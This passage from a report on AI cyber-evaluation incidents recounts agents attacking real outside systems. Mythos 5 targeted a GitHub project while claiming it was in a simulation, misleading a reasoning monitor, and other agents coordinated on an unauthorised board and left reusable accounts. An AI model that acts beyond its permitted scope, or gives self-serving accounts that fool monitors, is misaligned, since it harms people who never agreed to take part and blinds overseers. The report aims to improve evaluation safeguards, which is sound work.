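The incident also made the results less reliable. One agent left public messages for others working on the same challenge, along with accounts they could reuse, and later agents found and used them. Evaluators can reset every machine in a range between runs but not the internet, so runs that share it lack the independence that success rates and pass@k assume.

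OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed incidents of their own in the same months, from evaluations with quite different network arrangements.

| Evaluation | Internet access the evaluator intended | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's ranges | Open | No stated limits, some faulty prompts and no live monitoring |
| OpenAI's hacking evaluation | Only an internal service for software packages | The restriction failed and agents reached a real company |
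| CTF challenges from Anthropic's partner | None | The connection was open by mistake and the prompts set no scope |

In the OpenAI case, agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, over several days. They coordinated on an unauthorised message board, as described in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Hexnode (2026) mentions a separate OpenAI disclosure that a model exploited a real website during a misconfigured CTF exercise.

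Anthropic (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models got into real systems during exercises that one outside partner had built. The prompts said there was no internet access. In July, Anthropic had described the first three as close to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September, it had withdrawn that explanation. It found that Mythos 5 had interpreted strong evidence of a real network in whatever way let it continue, and Anthropic said it should not have relied so heavily on the model's own account.

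Such cases seem rare. METR (2026) made an initial scan of its own evaluations and found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. Anthropic searched about 481 million records and found no other incidents as severe as the four. But most of those records did not come from hacking tests, where the agent is told to attack something and its safeguards are off. Mythos 5's rate of 9 in 43 on AISI's ranges is more relevant to evaluators working under similar conditions.

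### Clear rules and solvable tasks

The easiest precaution is to confirm that the agent can solve the task as set. Running a reference solution would catch a broken target, but it might miss a faulty prompt like AISI's, because the script doesn't rely on the prompt. Someone also has to read the exact prompt each agent receives and check that the intended solution follows from it. This may take an expert days for a long range. It is impossible on a network with no planted path, so the prompt should at least let the agent stop and report that it found no permitted route.

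The prompt should state which systems the agent may attack, what it may look up, and that everything else is off limits. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends including only rules the evaluator will enforce, because rules that are too strict also distort the score. CAISI once forbade agents to look up any additional information about a vulnerability, although it considered downloading and studying the affected program reasonable. It now allows this, forbids published analyses and attack code, and warns agents that causing the required effect by some other means counts as failure.

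Clear instructions change an agent's behaviour, but they can't contain it. When Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from a point shortly before the GitHub attack, the model began the attack 83% of the time. This fell to 13% when the researchers edited its notes to warn that real people could be harmed, according to Infobae. Once the attack had started, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of reruns, or 5% with explicit evidence that the developers were real.

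Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that three other models began the attack in 0% to 13% of comparable reruns. She describes AISI's own experiments, in which Mythos 5 often acknowledged the harm and carried on. All these percentages come from replaying one incident and may not hold elsewhere, but they are a good reason to put the rules at the start of the prompt and enforce them outside the model.

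### Watching runs and reading the records

AISI and Anthropic are both introducing live monitoring, which can stop an action before it reaches anyone. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour from its incidents, although this is easier than catching new behaviour.

A different monitor, which reads the model's reasoning after the run, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it also accepted the model's claims about a simulation. A monitor should therefore check where the agent is connecting and what it is sending, whatever reasons the agent gives. This approach produces false alarms that interrupt valid runs, and it requires someone to be available to respond at any hour. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents took between 10 and 34 hours of active work.

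Reviewing run records finds cheating after it has happened, including cases that no rule anticipated, but the work is slow. At one hour per record, one person would need about 36 working weeks to read the 1,435 runs in the CTF-Abacus study. AISI reports that it needed software to systematically review 6,390 records, many of them dozens of pages long.

CAISI has several language models compare transcripts with the intended solution and flag anything suspicious, and people then check the flags. Its *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* mentions Inspect Scout, a free tool for this work that AISI developed with Meridian Labs. Automated searches still miss things. Anthropic's first scan, of about 141,000 records, left out a group that contained the fourth incident.

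Evaluators who have reviewed the records should report disputed solves separately. For each set of challenges, they can publish how many flags came from demonstrated attacks, correct reasoning, exposed files, outside solutions and broken rules, then give the score with and without the doubtful solves. This makes the results longer and requires some debatable judgements. But unlike a single corrected score, it shows readers how much the result depends on those judgements and lets them apply a different rule if they disagree.

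### Whether to allow internet access

AISI gave agents internet access on the reasonable grounds that a human attacker would have it. An attacker can look up documentation, download a tool or read about a newly published flaw, and an agent that cannot do these things may fail for reasons that would not apply outside the test. A result that understates how dangerous a model could be may lead people to release it with weak safeguards.

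Giving an agent web access is only partly realistic. The agent can find the answer to an old contest challenge online, which makes its task easier than that of a real attacker, who has no published guide to breaking into a particular company.

Agents can also get most of the legitimate benefit of internet access from a small part of the internet. CAISI found that agents most often used it to install software, followed in hacking tasks by reading documentation and using a website that helps with cryptography puzzles. CAISI now lets agents in its cyber evaluations install packages and reach a short list of approved sites. Evaluators could go further and keep copies of the packages and documentation on their own network, but they would have to maintain the copies, and an agent would occasionally fail because something was missing.

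The people at risk from open internet access have not agreed to take part. The GitHub maintainer gained nothing from AISI's test and had to fend off an attack by a government-run agent. Willison (2026) wrote in *Incident Report* that he was surprised AISI had no network restrictions, and that with safeguards also off, attacks on real targets were entirely unsurprising. AISI has since decided that internet access needs an active justification each time, and its Zero Energy agents had none.

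Restricting internet access is the right default for tests of capable models without safeguards. Where access might change a result, the evaluator can measure the effect by running a few tasks both with open access and with access limited to approved sites. If the scores barely differ, open access adds risk and provides almost no information. If they differ a lot, the evaluator should find out which sites account for the gain and approve those.

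Restrictions can also fail, as OpenAI's did, or be missing when everyone believes they are in place, as in the exercises from Anthropic's partner. Siddik (2026), in *Cyber-Capable AI Agents*, therefore recommends listing every tool, credential and network path before a run and testing the paths, keeping network records as well as the agent's own, and deciding in advance who can pause the run and who will notify anyone affected. Testing the connection from inside the agent's machine takes minutes, and doing so before each evaluation would have revealed the open connection in the partner's exercises.
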